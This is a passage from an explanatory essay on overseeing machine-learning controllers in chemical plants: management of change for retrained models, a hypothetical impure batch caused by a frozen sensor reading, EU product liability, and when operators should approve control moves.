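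### Does retraining count as a change?

Management of change is the procedure a plant uses to review a modification before making it. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires it for processes that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Before making a change, the company must record the technical basis for it, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. EU law on major accident hazards requires a similar procedure.

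The US rule does not mention machine learning, but the safer interpretation is that retraining a model triggers a review, at least on a process the rule covers. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the original design specification, and a company might argue that a retrained model with the same inputs and limits qualifies, as a new pump of the same type would. Unlike the pump, though, a retrained model may respond differently from the one it replaces when given the same readings, and that difference is usually the reason for retraining. An appendix to the rule also lists "computer program revisions" among its examples of equipment changes.

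Fully reviewing every version would be impractical at plants that retrain daily, like the two chiller sites. A plant can instead review the retraining procedure once, including the data it may use and the tests each version must pass. Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment when a high-risk system that continues to learn changes in ways that the provider planned in advance and the original assessment covered. The table shows how a plant might divide the work.

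| Change | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| New model parameters; same inputs, reward and limits | Agreed tests, a version record and a named person who accepts the result |
| New sensor, new reward or wider limits | Full management of change |
| Advisory mode to automatic mode | Full management of change and a new hazard analysis |
| Plant modified but model unchanged | Full management of change, including tests of the old model on the new plant |

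The case in the last row is easy to miss because nobody has changed the software. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. ENEOS Materials faced this situation when engineers modified its plant during a maintenance shutdown.

How often to retrain a plant's model is a safety decision. If one new version in 200 is dangerous and tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, a dangerous version will reach the plant about once every five and a half years with daily retraining, compared with about once every 170 years with monthly retraining. Monthly retraining leaves the model up to a month out of date, but where equipment changes slowly there is little reason to accept the higher risk of retraining daily.

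### Tracing one bad batch

In a hypothetical case, a plant sells a product with a guaranteed purity of 99.0 per cent. A machine-learning supervisor, running in automatic mode, sets the heat target for the plant's column. On Monday evening the vendor releases a retrained model, version 42, which passes the agreed tests. At 02:00 a data link fails, and software from the integrator, the company that connected the model to the plant, keeps repeating the last purity reading of 99.4 per cent. Because that reading is above the guarantee, the model gradually lowers the heat. The operator's screen also shows 99.4, without a warning. At 06:00 the laboratory measures 98.7 per cent. By then the plant has made 60 tonnes of unsaleable product.

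| Question | Record | Whose decision it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Who allowed automatic mode, and within what limits? | Management-of-change file | The plant owner's managers |
| Which model was running? | Version log and test results | The vendor's, and that of whoever accepted the tests |
| What readings did it receive? | Inputs, marked as measured or filled in | The integrator's, or the owner's if it chose how to fill gaps |
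| What did it command? | Command log under the model's own identity | Nobody's that night; the vendor's training produced the rule |
| What could the operator see? | Screen and alarm history | That of whoever designed and approved the display |
| What did the operator do? | Log of overrides and mode changes | The operator's |

Investigators can then run both versions of the controller on the inputs recorded that night. If versions 41 and 42 both lower the heat, the retraining made no difference. Investigators can also run version 42 with the gap marked as missing data. If it switches to fallback control, the repeated reading prevented that switch on the night. A replay cannot show exactly how the column would have responded to other commands, but here it is enough to shift attention from the operator to the data link.

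Without the third record, the log would store only the number 99.4, and investigators would probably conclude, wrongly, that the analyser was working and the model was at fault. Limited storage doesn't justify leaving anything out, since a thousand signals recorded every second, at eight bytes each, take up about 250 gigabytes a year. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a customer can complain later than that.

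The plant owner normally has to replace the batch or refund the price, whatever software was running, because the customer's contract is with the owner. The owner can then try to recover the loss from the integrator or the vendor. The claim against the integrator is strong if the contract required it to mark missing data, but weak if the owner had asked for gaps to be filled with the last value, as Petuum's system did unless the customer preferred another method. The vendor may be able to show that its model responded correctly to the readings it received, but the owner could reply that a competent vendor would have tested for a frozen signal. The operator, an employee who had no sign of trouble, would be unlikely to owe anything.

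The size of the loss also affects how much the owner can recover. If the owner can sell the batch at a discount of €300 a tonne, the loss is €18,000, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that. If the impure product stops a customer's factory, the loss could run into millions, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability well below that. The owner may then bear most of the loss even if the records show that the vendor caused it.

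### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

EU countries have to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property. It leaves purely commercial losses, such as a company's loss from a bad batch, to contract and national law.

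The result would be different if the model's error caused a vessel to burst and injure a worker. The worker could claim against the software's maker by showing that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without proving negligence. Such a claim could succeed despite the responsibility gap Matthias described.

A vendor's records can also affect its liability. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. It may also presume a defect if a worker faces excessive technical difficulty in proving one, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. A vendor that kept no record of version 42 would therefore be in a worse position than one whose records showed an ordinary, well-tested model.

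A manufacturer can usually defend itself against liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, such as retraining the model. If the plant owner retrains the model without the manufacturer and the change is substantial, the owner may become liable as a manufacturer. A contract should therefore state who may retrain the model, who tests the result and who can restore the previous version.

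### Should a person approve every action?

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay about AI in general, proposes limits that would go further than the guidance and the AI Act. They would apply to systems that can change their behaviour without a training process that involves a person. The reasoning is that a system which cannot improve itself needs somebody to improve it, and that person has a chance to apply human judgement. The essay suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop. Its estimate that this would make people about 20 per cent safer is a guess, with no calculation given.

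In a plant, the case for requiring operator approval is strongest where other protection would not catch the harm. A safety instrumented system would not have responded to the 60 tonnes of impure product, but an operator asked to approve each reduction in heat might have wondered why the purity reading had not moved for an hour. Approval also leaves a clear record of who made the decision.

The engineer Jordan Reynolds replied below the essay that closed-loop optimisation is already routine in industry, and that most advanced process manufacturing has used model predictive control with neural networks or similar methods since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting the rate, direction and size of each change. Reynolds argues that any rule on human involvement should start from how control engineers have already solved the problem.

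He is right that automatic optimisation has a long history, and a rule requiring approval of every action would ban much of it. His claim about neural networks is harder to accept, because he gives no figures and most of the early predictive controllers used simple models fitted to plant tests. Decades of experience with those models are weaker evidence about a neural network that turns measurements directly into valve commands. Limits on each change can also fail to stop a long drift, as happened with the language model in Rosenthal's simulation.

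The two sides partly discuss different things, since the essay's main concern is systems that modify themselves, while Reynolds defends systems that correct a process. A predictive controller with a frozen model corrects the process without modifying itself. A plant could therefore require a person to approve every new model and every wider limit, and still let the approved model move the valves. This would preserve most of the judgement that the essay argues for, with very little loss of speed.

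Requiring operators to approve every control move is a poor safeguard when moves are frequent, because operators stop examining them. Their approval then mainly serves to place them in the "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for failures they had little control over. Approval makes more sense for moves that are rare, large and slow enough to assess.

An approval threshold has to apply to the total change as well as to each step. If only moves of more than two points need approval, a controller can still shift a target by ten points without approval, in ten steps of one point. A rule that also requires approval for a total change of more than three points in an hour would stop the controller at the fourth step within that hour.
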